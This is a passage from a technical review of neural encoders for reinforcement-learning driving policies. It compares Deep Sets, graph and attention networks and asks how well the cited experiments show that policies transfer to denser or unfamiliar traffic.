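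The restricted Deep Sets policy also outscored the unrestricted fixed-list policy, which had trained on denser scenes, at 30, 50 and 70 cars, though only narrowly at 70. At 90 cars it scored 117.1 against the fixed-list policy's 121.2, so at that density training on denser scenes mattered more than the choice of network.

The reason the fixed list held up at 90 cars is less clear, but the arrangement of its slots may have helped. Training with six cars would leave the seventh slot of a distance-sorted list untrained. In a list arranged by lane, six cars can occupy different slots at different times, so all the commonly used slots get some training. The list also takes in at most twelve cars, whereas Deep Sets adds up fourteen embeddings after training on sums of six or fewer, which can take the sum outside its trained range. Huegle and colleagues mention the maximum as an alternative to the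 sum but give no scores for it, so their results don't show whether the pooling caused the loss.

### Invariance does not explain the ranking

Set2Set is permutation invariant, like Deep Sets, and it had the lowest score in every column of both tables. It contains an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory from one step to the next. At each step the LSTM produces a query vector, and the product of this vector with each car's features is used to compute that car's attention weight. The LSTM then takes the weighted average of the cars' features as input for the next step.

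The occupancy grid doesn't depend on the order of the list either, and it lost more from restricted training than any other input. Even the fixed list is invariant to order in this experiment, because a car's lane and distance determine its slot. Shuffling the simulator's internal list of cars would not change any of the four policies' decisions, so the experiment compares ways of achieving invariance and includes no network without it.

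Other differences could also explain the ranking, though the experiment does not show which of them do. What Deep Sets learns about a slow car in one lane also affects how it processes a slow car in another, while a network given the fixed list must learn this separately for each slot. The grid records distances less precisely. Set2Set takes averages of the cars' raw distances, speeds and lanes, so it summarises the scene in far fewer numbers than the 80-component sum. Huegle and colleagues also note that recurrent networks are hard to train, and Set2Set's standard deviation of 27 points suggests that some of its runs went badly.

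### Five lanes and noisy sensors

When the policies trained on the three-lane ring drove on five lanes, Deep Sets kept more of its performance than the grid network in heavy traffic. Huegle and colleagues suggest that this is because the grid is five lanes wide and centered on the ego vehicle, so it leaves out the lanes on the far right when the vehicle is in the far left lane. Those lanes would matter more in heavy traffic. Huegle and colleagues call this a hypothesis that needs more analysis. If it is right, a wider grid might solve the problem.

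With 90 cars, the extra lanes also increase the average spacing within each lane from about 33 m on three lanes to about 56 m on five. The number of cars in sensor range stays about the same, so the test mainly covers new configurations and lane positions.

A final test added random noise to the distances and speeds that the Deep Sets policy received, but left each car's lane correct. Performance fell only slightly at both noise levels. The test covered only Deep Sets, so it doesn't show whether the set encoder handles noise better than a fixed list.

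### What the scores leave out

The safety module overrides unsafe lane changes, so a policy that often requests them in dense traffic loses some speed but doesn't crash. The tables therefore can't show how dangerous the policy's decisions were.

Dense traffic also narrows the differences in score between networks. After unrestricted training, the gap between the best and the worst network is 50.5 points with 30 cars and 16.7 points with 90, since a car boxed in on all sides gains little from choosing its lane well. Even a passive driver scores well above zero, because driving at half the target speed still earns a reward of 0.5 per step, so percentage losses can understate the drop in performance. With 90 cars, Deep Sets scored 9.7 points lower after restricted training than after unrestricted training, which is more than half of the 16.7-point gap.

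### A graph network with collisions in the score

*Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning for Behavior Generation in Semantic Environments* (Hart and Knoll, 2020) tested a different kind of set-based network, on a task where the ego vehicle can crash. Its graph neural network treats each vehicle as a node and links it to others nearby. For every link, each layer computes a message from the two vehicles' states and their relative position. The layer then adds up the messages that arrive at each vehicle and uses the sum to update that vehicle's state. After three layers, information can reach the ego vehicle from cars it is not directly linked to. The policy reads only the ego vehicle's node, which has the same size however many cars there are.

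The task was to move from the right lane of a simulated highway to the left lane. The policy was trained with PPO and controlled steering and acceleration directly. At most twelve vehicles were present. Their number varied between scenarios, and also within them as cars left the simulation at the end of the road. The other cars followed the IDM and stayed in their lanes. For comparison, Hart and Knoll trained an ordinary network whose input listed the three nearest vehicles in order of distance. They tested both networks in 100 scenarios, first with accurate distances and then with noise that changed the order of the cars.

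| Network | Distances | Lane change completed | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accurate | 81.0% | 18.2% |
| Graph | Accurate | 81.6% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary | Noisy | 70.0% | 28.2% |
| Graph | Noisy | 80.4% | 12.6% |

With accurate distances, the success rates were nearly the same. The graph network had fewer collisions, but with only 100 scenarios, the seven-point difference could be chance. With noise, the difference was larger and less likely to be chance. The collision rates were high partly because the team didn't check whether every scenario had a safe solution.

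Hart and Knoll conclude that graph networks are more robust to the number and order of vehicles. Their experiment does not support the claim about number, because both networks trained and drove in the same range of traffic, with no vehicle counts reserved for the test. It does support the claim about order, but the graph network's advantage may not come only from how it handles order. Noise in the distances can reorder the ordinary network's three cars, but it can also replace one of them with a car farther away. The graph network is less affected by such replacements because it receives information about more of the surrounding traffic.

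The design links each vehicle to its three nearest neighbours, which could help with larger numbers of vehicles because even a crowded scene adds few messages to any single sum. That would keep the sums closer to their trained range than in Deep Sets, which adds up every car in view.

### Later tests with held-out densities

A more recent experiment did use more vehicles in testing (20 to 25) than in training (6 to 18). In *Hierarchical GNN-Based Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Queue-Jump Lane and Emergency Vehicle*, Su (2026) trained groups of connected cars to clear a path for an ambulance on a 200 m road in SUMO. Two of the methods used graph networks, one of which added a planning level. Two others, MAAC and QMIX, are established methods for training groups of agents and did not use a graph. The table gives the ambulance's travel time in seconds.

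| Method | All training traffic | 12–18 vehicles | 20–25 vehicles (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAC | 22.1 | 26.9 | 31.2 |
| QMIX | 21.3 | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| Graph network | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| Graph network with planner | 15.8 | 18.3 | 18.7 |

At the new density, travel times were longer than the average over all training traffic, by about 40% for the methods without a graph and about 20% for the graph networks. Part of this increase is due to the denser traffic itself, so the middle column is a better baseline, although it comes from tests in which 67% of the ordinary cars were connected and may not be exactly comparable with the other columns. Relative to that baseline, the ambulance's travel time rose by less than a second with the graph networks and by about four seconds with the other two methods.

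Su also reports the percentage of performance that each method retained, but most of these figures don't match the travel times. For the graph network with a planner, 15.8 divided by 18.7 gives the stated 84.5%. The same calculation gives 70.8% for MAAC instead of the stated 64.9%, and 83.2% for the simpler graph network instead of 77.6%. The proposed method's lead is therefore smaller than the stated percentages imply, though the graph networks remain ahead either way.

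How much of this lead comes from the graph is less clear. MAAC chooses only between yielding and not yielding, whereas the proposed method also controls acceleration and lane position continuously. MAAC's cars receive information about four neighbours, and the graph covers many more. Su lists a version of the proposed method without the graph, but its travel time and collision rate are identical to MAAC's, so it doesn't seem to be a separate test of the graph. The task is also cooperative, so adding vehicles enlarges the team that the policy controls, while the lane-change experiment has a single learner among independent drivers.

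*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports a held-out test of three policies, each driving a single car on the streets of the CARLA simulator. The policies trained among 20 vehicles, then drove with 0, 20 and 40. They differ in their training rewards, and two of them use rewards from models that relate images to text. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | No vehicles | 20 vehicles (as in training) | 40 vehicles |
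|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| VLM-RL | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 70% | 57% | 33% |

All three policies completed fewer routes among 40 vehicles than among 20. They did better in an empty town than in the traffic they had trained in, even though an empty town is as much a departure from training as a crowded one. The difficulty of the traffic clearly matters a great deal, and measuring how much of the decline among 40 vehicles comes from unfamiliarity would require a policy trained at that density.

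The study says that its own method, DriveVLM-RL, degrades most gracefully, but this depends on the measure. When the number of vehicles rose from 20 to 40, DriveVLM-RL's success rate fell by 24 percentage points, compared with 13 for VLM-RL. Its collisions rose less, from 0.2 to 0.3 per episode, while VLM-RL's rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The experiment compares rewards, so it provides no evidence about set encoders.

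### Results by density that are not transfer tests

Many studies report scores for several traffic densities without holding any of them out of training. *DQ-GAT* (2021), for example, combines Q-learning with a graph attention network in CARLA. On a roundabout that was absent from training, its success rate was 87% in regular traffic and 78% in dense traffic, while a rule-based driver's rate fell from 88% to 57%. Traffic density varied at random during training, so dense traffic was not new to the policy.

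A result can also look like transfer when the policy was retrained for each test. *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network* (2026) increases the maximum number of observed vehicles from 5 to 10, 15 and 20, along with the density of the traffic, but trains a new policy from scratch for each setting. The average speed stays competitive, which shows that the network can learn to drive with 20 vehicles in its input, but a policy trained with five might still fail with 20.

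The training method can strongly affect how well a policy copes with more vehicles, even when the input stays the same. *DiDrive* (2026) compared seven methods that learned from the same recorded CARLA data and received the same 307 input numbers. When the number of vehicles in the test rose from 20 to 60, the success rate of Implicit Q-Learning, an established method, fell from 77% to 33%. The rate for Conservative Q-Learning, also an established method, fell only from 86% to 74%, and the rate for the study's own method fell from 92% to 85%. The description of the recorded data doesn't give its traffic density, so these figures measure sensitivity to density, but not necessarily how well the methods handle denser traffic than they were trained on. The differences between methods show that a comparison of two architectures needs to use the same learning algorithm for both.

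### Training on a wider range of traffic

A policy that will have to drive in dense traffic can be trained at more densities instead of being given a different network. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training policies with the same ordinary fully connected network design to overtake in CARLA. In high-density traffic, standard PPO succeeded in 62% of trials. PPO with a human-designed sequence of traffic densities and speeds, half of it in the densest traffic, reached 77%. The success rate was 93% when a vision-language model designed both the rewards and the sequence. The training sequence included the test densities, so the improvement comes from better preparation for familiar conditions.

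In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) tested policies at higher traffic densities than those used in training. They built a simulator called PGDrive, which assembles roads at random from blocks such as curves and intersections. One policy trained at a fixed density of 0.1 vehicles per lane per 10 m, and another at densities that varied between 0 and 0.4. The second was consistently better in the tests, including at 0.5 and 0.6, which neither had experienced in training.

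On the same scale, Huegle and colleagues' ring has a density of 0.1 with 30 cars and 0.3 with 90, so the densest PGDrive test was twice as dense as their fullest ring. Both PGDrive policies used the same fixed-size input of 240 simulated laser distances, the positions and headings of the four closest vehicles, and data on the car and its route. Li and colleagues therefore improved transfer to denser traffic without changing how the network received the surrounding vehicles. They did not test a set encoder under the same two training schemes, so it is unclear from their work whether one would have helped further once the training traffic was varied.

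## Comparisons of architectures in unchanged traffic

Many of the papers cited for generalisation in driving report policies trained and tested in the same kind of traffic. Their results show which architecture learns a task better from a given amount of experience, but this is weak evidence about transfer. For example, in the lane-change experiment of Huegle and colleagues, the grid network scored slightly higher than the fixed list at all four tabulated densities after training on the full range of traffic, but lower at all four after training on emptier scenes.

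### How ego-attention works

Leurent and Mercat designed an encoder called ego-attention for crossing a busy intersection. It receives seven numbers for each vehicle, including the ego vehicle: a presence flag, two coordinates, two velocity components, and the cosine and sine of the heading. The encoder processes them in five steps.

1. A small network, with the same weights for every vehicle, turns the seven numbers into an embedding of 64.
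2. A learned matrix turns the ego vehicle's embedding into a query, a list of 32 numbers that represents what the ego vehicle needs to know about.
3. A second matrix turns each vehicle's embedding into a key, also of 32 numbers, and a third turns it into a value. The key determines how well a vehicle matches the query, and the value holds the information to pass on.
4. The encoder multiplies the query and each key number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by √32, or about 5.7. It then converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
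5. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, with query $q$, keys $k_j$, values $v_j$ and key length $d$,

$$\text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Suppose a car approaching from the left has a score of 3, a car farther away on the right has a score of 1, and both the ego vehicle and a car that has already left the intersection have a score of 0. The weights are then 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, so most of the output describes the car on the left. If the cars appear in a different order, each key is still paired with the same value, so the sum doesn't change.

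Two of these attention heads work in parallel with separate matrices. The network combines their outputs, adds the result to the ego vehicle's embedding and computes the Q-values from the sum. In the trained policy, one head attended to cars from the left and the other to cars in front and on the right. In one scene, a car's weight dropped as soon as its heading showed that it was turning out of the way, and the ego vehicle accelerated.

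Because the attention weights must sum to 1, including the ego vehicle's own key allows weight to go to the ego vehicle when no other car matters. In one recorded crossing, most of the weight moved there once the way was clear. The output is still a weighted mean, though, so irrelevant cars can dilute it in scenes larger than those in training.

### Three inputs at one intersection

Leurent and Mercat compared ego-attention with a fixed list and an occupancy grid at a simulated four-way intersection with up to 15 vehicles in view. The policy chose only whether to speed up, slow down or do neither. It received a reward of 1 per step at full speed and −5 for a collision. The other cars followed the IDM, and those without priority also braked if they predicted a collision within three seconds.

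The fixed-list policy drove fast and crashed often. The grid policy learned to brake before the intersection, but then waited until all the traffic had cleared. The ego-attention policy also slowed down, but it drove through gaps when the approaching cars were far enough away or slow enough, and it earned considerably more reward than the other two.

The three networks had between 30,000 and 34,000 adjustable weights each, used the same learning algorithm and settings, and trained for 4,000 episodes. Leurent and Mercat repeated the training with 120 random seeds, so the ranking is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment shows that ego-attention learned this crossing faster. But the performance figures are training curves, and the same random generator produced all the traffic, so the experiment includes no test in unfamiliar traffic.

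Leurent and Mercat's comparison also doesn't show that the attention weights caused the improvement. Ego-attention processes every car with the same parameters, while the fixed-list network had to learn separately about each of 14 slots. A Deep Sets network would have shared its parameters across cars without using attention, but the comparison did not include one.

### Attention and Deep Sets in three scenarios

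Contreras, Poh and colleagues made that comparison in *Learning High-Level Decision Making*. They also tested their own network, DecisionPerceiver, and a Deep Sets variant called LFFDS, which adds learned Fourier features (sine and cosine waves of the input numbers). DecisionPerceiver computes a key and a value for each surrounding car. Its four queries are learned in training and stay the same in every scene, rather than being computed from the ego vehicle.

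All four networks were trained with PPO in highway-env, and each was then tested for 500 episodes in its training scenario. Episodes that ended early usually ended in a crash.

| Scenario | Network | Speed (m/s) | Reward | Ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Deep Sets | 27.5 | 32.7 | 8.8% |
| Highway | LFFDS | 28.1 | 32.7 | 18.0% |
| Highway | Ego-attention | 29.1 | 36.3 | 0% |
| Highway | DecisionPerceiver | 29.3 | 34.7 | 0% |
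| Intersection | Deep Sets | 7.0 | 4.2 | 32.6% |
| Intersection | LFFDS | 7.1 | 4.3 | 33.2% |
| Intersection | Ego-attention | 6.9 | 4.5 | 27.4% |
| Intersection | DecisionPerceiver | 8.2 | 4.2 | 43.2% |
| Roundabout | Deep Sets | 9.8 | 17.9 | 5.4% |
| Roundabout | LFFDS | 10.1 | 17.9 | 5.2% |
| Roundabout | Ego-attention | 9.3 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Roundabout | DecisionPerceiver | 10.0 | 18.1 | 0% |

The attention networks were clearly safer on the highway and the roundabout. Results were mixed at the intersection, although it should have favoured these networks most because the cars have to negotiate there. DecisionPerceiver was the fastest and had by far the most early endings. The rate of early endings was about five percentage points higher for Deep Sets than for ego-attention, a difference that could be due to chance in 500 episodes.

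Ego-attention, the older of the two attention designs, earned the highest reward in all three scenarios. PPO trains a policy to maximise reward, so reward is probably the fairest single measure. Contreras and colleagues instead emphasise speed and conclude that DecisionPerceiver had a collision rate five to eight times lower than the strongest baseline in two scenarios. Their tables don't support that claim, because ego-attention also had no episodes that ended early in those two scenarios.

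The ranking is less certain than Leurent and Mercat's because the averages are over test episodes, not repeated training runs. DecisionPerceiver also used a finer set of nine actions, such as half a lane change, instead of the usual five. On the highway, the finer actions alone raised its reward. Contreras and colleagues report identical training settings for all the networks but don't state which actions the others had. If the others had only five, part of DecisionPerceiver's advantage in speed could come from its extra actions.

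They tested only DecisionPerceiver in denser traffic, and they retrained the policy for each setting, so the test measures capacity instead of transfer. Each time the limit on observed vehicles rose by five, the average speed fell by 15% to 30%, so the policy for 20 vehicles drove at roughly a third to three-fifths of the speed of the policy for five. Denser traffic slows any driver, so without another architecture for comparison, it is unclear how much of the decline was avoidable.

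### DecisionPerceiver also pools

Contreras and colleagues criticise Deep Sets for collapsing all the cars into one vector, which they argue makes interactions between cars hard to learn. They write that DecisionPerceiver uses no permutation-invariant operator such as pooling. However, its attention layer is such an operator. For a learned query $q_i$, the layer computes

$$z_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})\, v_j}{\sum_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

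The query is the same in every scene, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ depend only on car $j$. Each term in either sum therefore depends on a single car, and reordering the cars changes neither sum.

The layer is a special case of Deep Sets. For each car, φ computes a term for the numerator and a term for the denominator. The encoder sums each over the cars, and ρ divides the first total by the second. DecisionPerceiver does this for four queries, which preserves more detail than a single weighted mean. Ordinary Deep Sets can also preserve more detail with a longer embedding.

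Avoiding invariant pooling therefore can't explain DecisionPerceiver's results. If DecisionPerceiver does learn more easily than Deep Sets, a likelier reason is that the weighted mean is a useful form to build into the network.

### Whether pooling loses interactions

A slow truck 60 m ahead in the left lane hardly matters to the ego vehicle if an even slower car is 30 m ahead in the same lane, because the ego vehicle would get stuck behind the car first. In Deep Sets, φ produces the same embedding for the truck whether or not the car is there, so ρ has to derive from the sum that the car is in the way. Pooling need not lose such interactions if the embedding is long enough, but it can make them harder to learn.

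Ego-attention and DecisionPerceiver have much the same difficulty. The truck's score and value don't depend on the car in front of it, and the car only reduces the truck's share of the total weight. In self-attention, every vehicle has its own query, which the encoder compares with the keys of all the others. The truck's vector can therefore change when there is a car in front of it, before the encoder combines the scene into one summary. All three encoders use attention, so the important distinction is whether an encoder compares the surrounding vehicles with each other.

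These comparisons take computation. The table counts the query–key scores that one attention head computes.

| Encoder | Compares surrounding cars with each other | Scores with 14 cars | Scores with 28 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | No | 0 | 0 |
| Ego-attention | No | 15 | 29 |
| DecisionPerceiver | No | 56 | 112 |
| Self-attention, including the ego vehicle | Yes | 225 | 841 |

The computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the number of cars. Contreras and colleagues raise this as an objection to attention in general, but it does not apply to ego-attention, which has only one query and needs fewer scores than DecisionPerceiver. A car's computer can easily compute a few hundred scores, but the computation adds up over billions of training steps. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a Deep Sets policy trained on 630 years of simulated driving,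 while a similarly sized Transformer (a network built from attention layers) trained on 57 years with the same hardware and training time.

Attention can also need more training steps. At the roundabout, the attention policies took about 1.5 million steps to settle at a steady speed, whereas the Deep Sets policies drove at nearly constant speed throughout training. Contreras and colleagues point out that only about two other vehicles are usually nearby, which gives a simpler network an advantage. On the highway, the attention policies learned faster than the Deep Sets policies. DecisionPerceiver reached 28.5 m/s by the first evaluation, after 100,000 steps, and ego-attention took 500,000 steps to do about as well.

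Duan and colleagues found low errors with sum pooling on six artificial functions. Each function computes one or more numbers for each vehicle separately, then takes their minimum, maximum, mean or a similar summary. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because none of the functions depends on a relation between two surrounding vehicles, such as the gap between them.

### Deep Scenes and links between cars

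More direct evidence comes from *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019), which adds a graph to the group's earlier Deep Sets policy. The graph links each car to the nearest car ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side, and the links are stronger between closer cars. Before the encoder adds up the cars' embeddings, a graph layer mixes each embedding with those of the linked cars. A truck's embedding, for example, can therefore reflect the car in front of it.

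The team tested this network, Graph-Q, on the three-lane ring from their earlier experiment. The training traffic had 30 to 60 cars and the tests had 30 to 90, so the densest tests went beyond the training range. Graph-Q scored higher than Deep Sets in all but very light traffic. With 90 cars, the difference was statistically significant over ten training runs (p = 0.0011). But neither network was also trained with 90 cars for comparison, so it is unclear whether Graph-Q transferred better or was simply better suited to dense traffic.

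Another network in the comparison encodes only the cars directly ahead and behind in the three nearest lanes, so it never encodes more than six, however dense the traffic is. It concatenates their embeddings instead of adding them up. This network also did better than Deep Sets in heavy traffic, and Graph-Q's lead over it with 90 cars was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.085). A short list of well-chosen cars may therefore be nearly as good as a graph.

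Huegle and colleagues then removed the links between other cars, keeping only those between the ego vehicle and its neighbours, and the policy performed only slightly worse. They concluded that the ego vehicle's interactions with its direct neighbours matter most. The result suggests that lane changes on this ring depend little on how other cars affect each other.

The paper's other contribution, Deep Scenes, lets a policy take in several types of object. A vehicle's input is its distance, speed, lane and length. A lane's input is the distance to its start and end, whether it is open, and its position relative to the ego vehicle. The two types need different processing, so each type $k$ has its own network $\phi^k$:

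$$\text{scene} = \rho\left(\sum_k \sum_{x \in X_k} \phi^k(x)\right)$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of objects of type $k$. The networks share their last layer, which encourages them to map all object types to a common feature space so that a single sum can combine them. A version with separate ρ networks for vehicles and lanes performed worse. Deep Scenes can also include the graph layer before the sum.

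The Deep Scenes test used a ring with extra fast lanes along two 250 m sections and a mix of cars, trucks and motorcycles. Training and testing both used 30 to 90 vehicles, so the density was not new. The learned policy spent 39% of its driving time in the fast lane, which SUMO's rule-based driver rarely used. The version without a graph did slightly better this time. The team suggests this may be because there were fewer interactions to deal with.

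An ordinary Deep Sets policy that received the lane data as a fixed list, with dummy values for missing lanes, performed about as well as a policy that received the same data as a variable-size set. A policy that received data only on its own lane and the two beside it did far worse because it had no information about the fast lane.

### Attention with fewer collisions at intersections

Leng and colleagues used self-attention followed by ego-attention, so their encoder compares the surrounding cars with each other before summarising them for the ego vehicle. They criticise Duan and colleagues' sum for giving every car equal weight. The addition does weight all the embeddings equally, but φ can make an irrelevant car's embedding close to zero.

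The policies turned left, went straight or turned right at an intersection without traffic lights, with up to ten other vehicles at the start. The experiment also tested a safety method that estimates the risk of an action and corrects it if it seems too dangerous. The table gives the collision rates with and without each part.

| Policy | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
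| Risk correction only | 13.2% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Attention only | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Both | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Attention reduced collisions in all three tasks. In the left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic, it reduced them by much more than risk correction did. The policies without attention used an ordinary fully connected network, so the comparison again doesn't show whether Deep Sets would have done as well. The test traffic came from the same generator as the training traffic, and the only stated change was that the policy made ten decisions per second instead of five.

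Leng and colleagues precisely define sensitivity to the order of the cars and give it as a reason for using attention, but they don't measure it. They could have done so by giving each policy the same scene with the cars listed in different orders and recording how much its action changed. Their attention policy's action would not change, by construction. The collision rates can't show how much of the improvement came from removing this sensitivity, because attention also changes how the network weighs and compares the cars.

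The information in the input can matter as much as the encoder. In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Transformer-based Scene Representation Learning for Decision-making*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave their policy the recent movements of up to five neighbouring vehicles and the routes each might take. Their attention encoder completed 88% of left turns, compared with 68% for a recurrent network with the same input. Without the routes, it completed 56% and also did worse than the recurrent network on all three roundabout routes, though better in a merging task. This last comparison may be unfair to attention, because the team seems to have removed the routes from a network that had already learned to use them.

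Success in the left turn rose to 94% with an additional training method that predicts how the scene will develop. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the difference between 88% and 94% could easily be chance. The tests used the same roads as training and changed only the random seeds and the settings for random variation in traffic. The encoder assumes that neighbouring vehicles don't interact with each other, so its success doesn't show that a policy needs to represent such interactions.

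### New scenes from the same recordings

*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025) compared six encoders in recorded traffic. The policies were trained on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested on other scenes from it, with the surrounding vehicles in log replay. The tests therefore presented new arrangements of vehicles within a familiar type of traffic. A scene counted as a success if the policy had no collision, stayed on the road and ran no red light.

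| Encoder | Success | Collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate encoder | 70.0% | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| Fully connected networks | 87.5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Attention with learned queries | 97.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Three other attention encoders | 95.9–96.3% | 2.4–2.7% | 1.0–1.4% |

The gap between the attention encoders and the others is far larger than the variation over three training runs. The four attention encoders differ little from each other, and the best one uses learned queries, as DecisionPerceiver does. The policy receives only the eight nearest vehicles or other moving objects, but the encoders also process the road, the traffic lights and the route. Attention reduced departures from the road as well as collisions, so its advantage doesn't come only from how it handles traffic. The six encoders did not include Deep Sets.

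The study tested transfer from Waymo scenes to nuPlan scenes and the reverse, but only for the attention encoder with learned queries. The policy trained on Waymo succeeded in 87.7% of nuPlan scenes, compared with 95.3% for a policy trained on nuPlan. Its collision rate was 1.9%, compared with 2.3% for the policy trained on nuPlan. By subtraction, most of its extra failures were red-light violations. In the other direction, the policy trained on nuPlan succeeded in 76.8% of Waymo scenes. Its collision rate there was 7.3%, about four times that of the policy trained on Waymo, but red-light violations again account for most of its failures. Charraut and colleagues did not repeat the test with the fully connected networks, so it is unknown whether the large advantage of attention would hold after a change of dataset.

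## Policies trained in varied simulated worlds and tested on outside benchmarks

Researchers can leave the network unchanged and vary the training world so widely that a new benchmark contains little the policy has not practised. An early step in this direction was MetaDrive (2021), a simulator from the group that built PGDrive. Like PGDrive, it generates roads and traffic at random. Policies trained on a few generated scenes did well on those scenes and much worse on held-out ones. Held-out performance improved as the number of training scenes grew. However, the held-out scenes came from the same generator, so the test covered only new roads and configurations of a familiar kind.

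*Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used recorded scenes instead. According to *SHRED* (2026), vehicles start from positions in the Waymo recordings and learn to drive with PPO. After self-play on thousands of scenes, the policy reached its goal in 99.8% of cases across 10,000 held-out scenes, and collisions and road departures together stayed below 0.8%. The test scenes also came from the same dataset as the training scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues later found that self-play policies collide far more often when other kinds of driver surround them, so an outside benchmark with its own traffic agents is a harder test.

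### How Gigaflow varies its world

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues tested a single policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on any of them (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It costs under $8,000, based on the stated rate of less than $5 per million km.

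The policy is a Deep Sets network with max pooling. One small network encodes each nearby road user, and others encode points along the lanes, points along the road edges, and stop lines. The encoder pools each type of object separately, and three layers of 1,024 units then process the combined result. The policy and the value function have separate networks with about three million weights each.

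In training, the policy receives data on at most the 20 nearest road users. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that a permutation-invariant network makes it easy to raise this limit at test time. Max pooling should help the network handle the larger number, but the benchmark scores don't show whether a policy trained with up to 20 road users makes good use of data on 40.

All the road users are copies of the policy, but the simulator varies them and their surroundings:

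| What varies | How it varies |
|---|---|
| Roads | 128 stretched, skewed or mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps |
| Vehicle size | 0.8 to 7 m long and 0.8 to 3 m wide |
| Response to throttle and steering | 0.8 to 1.25 times the standard response |
| Limits on speed and forward acceleration | 0.67 to 1.5 times the standard limits |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, with all lights off in 20% of episodes |
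| Erratic drivers | Up to 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake for no reason |

Gigaflow trains on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps, so the CARLA benchmark tests the policy with new traffic and vehicle physics but not on new roads. The nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks use new roads. Training on mirrored maps may have helped on nuPlan, which includes left-hand traffic in Singapore, because mirroring a town with right-hand traffic produces left-hand traffic.

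### Reward conditioning

Gigaflow's drivers also differ in what they try to achieve. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws random weights for the parts of a driver's reward, such as the penalties for collisions, for running red lights and for uncomfortable acceleration. It then gives these weights to the policy as part of its input. Training one policy on many rewards in this way is called reward conditioning. In symbols,

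$$a \sim \pi(a \mid o, w), \qquad r = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $o$ is what the vehicle observes, $r_k$ is one part of the reward and $w_k$ is its weight. The same network learns to drive cautiously with some reward weights and aggressively with others.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* follows Gigaflow's approach and uses a reward in which the collision penalty varies widely. A driver gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint on its route and loses $w(1 + 0.1v)$ for hitting another vehicle at speed $v$ (in m/s), where $w$ is between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, the penalty is 2 if $w$ is 1, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. If $w$ is 0.05, the penalty is only 0.1, so a driver that hits a car on the way to the next waypoint still gains 0.15 overall.

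The drivers behave differently as a result. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1. The weights are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so only 19% of randomly chosen pairs of vehicles would include such a vehicle.

Reward conditioning could help transfer because each driver receives its own reward weights but not those of the others. It therefore can't rely on the surrounding cars to be careful, even though the same network drives them. The method also lets researchers choose a driving style at test time without retraining.

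### Gigaflow on three benchmarks

The benchmarks differ in scenario length and in their traffic agents. CARLA's routes are 1 to 3 km long, and its rule-based cars can change lanes. CARLA also scripts some events, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds that start from real recordings. In both, versions of the IDM control the other vehicles, which follow lane centers in nuPlan and recorded paths in Waymax.

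Gigaflow's policy scored 93 out of 100 on the CARLA Leaderboard's test routes and 93.8 on nuPlan, and it collided in 0.43% of Waymax scenes. At the time, it outperformed the best specialised planners on all three benchmarks. The recorded human trajectories led to collisions in 0.61% of Waymax scenes, because the simulated cars around them did not move exactly as the real ones had.

The team reviewed every collision on nuPlan and Waymax. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four involved pedestrians who walked into the vehicle, and two involved other vehicles that ran red lights. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five. These are the developers' own judgements, but even the raw collision rates are low.

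Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. That figure comes from Gigaflow's own simulator, where the same policy drove every vehicle with weights that favoured safety, so it is weak evidence of how well the policy transfers to traffic with other drivers.

Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, vehicles had to merge from several highway lanes into one. Those in the leftmost lane still didn't merge reliably after 10 billion training steps, but all of them did after 100 billion.

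### A similar encoder with much worse results

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, published in August 2026, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried the same approach for a car they hope to run in their city. They trained two policies in a modified version of PufferDrive, on a map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a 200 m square, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians. The policies received data on the 63 nearest objects and the 200 nearest pieces of road.

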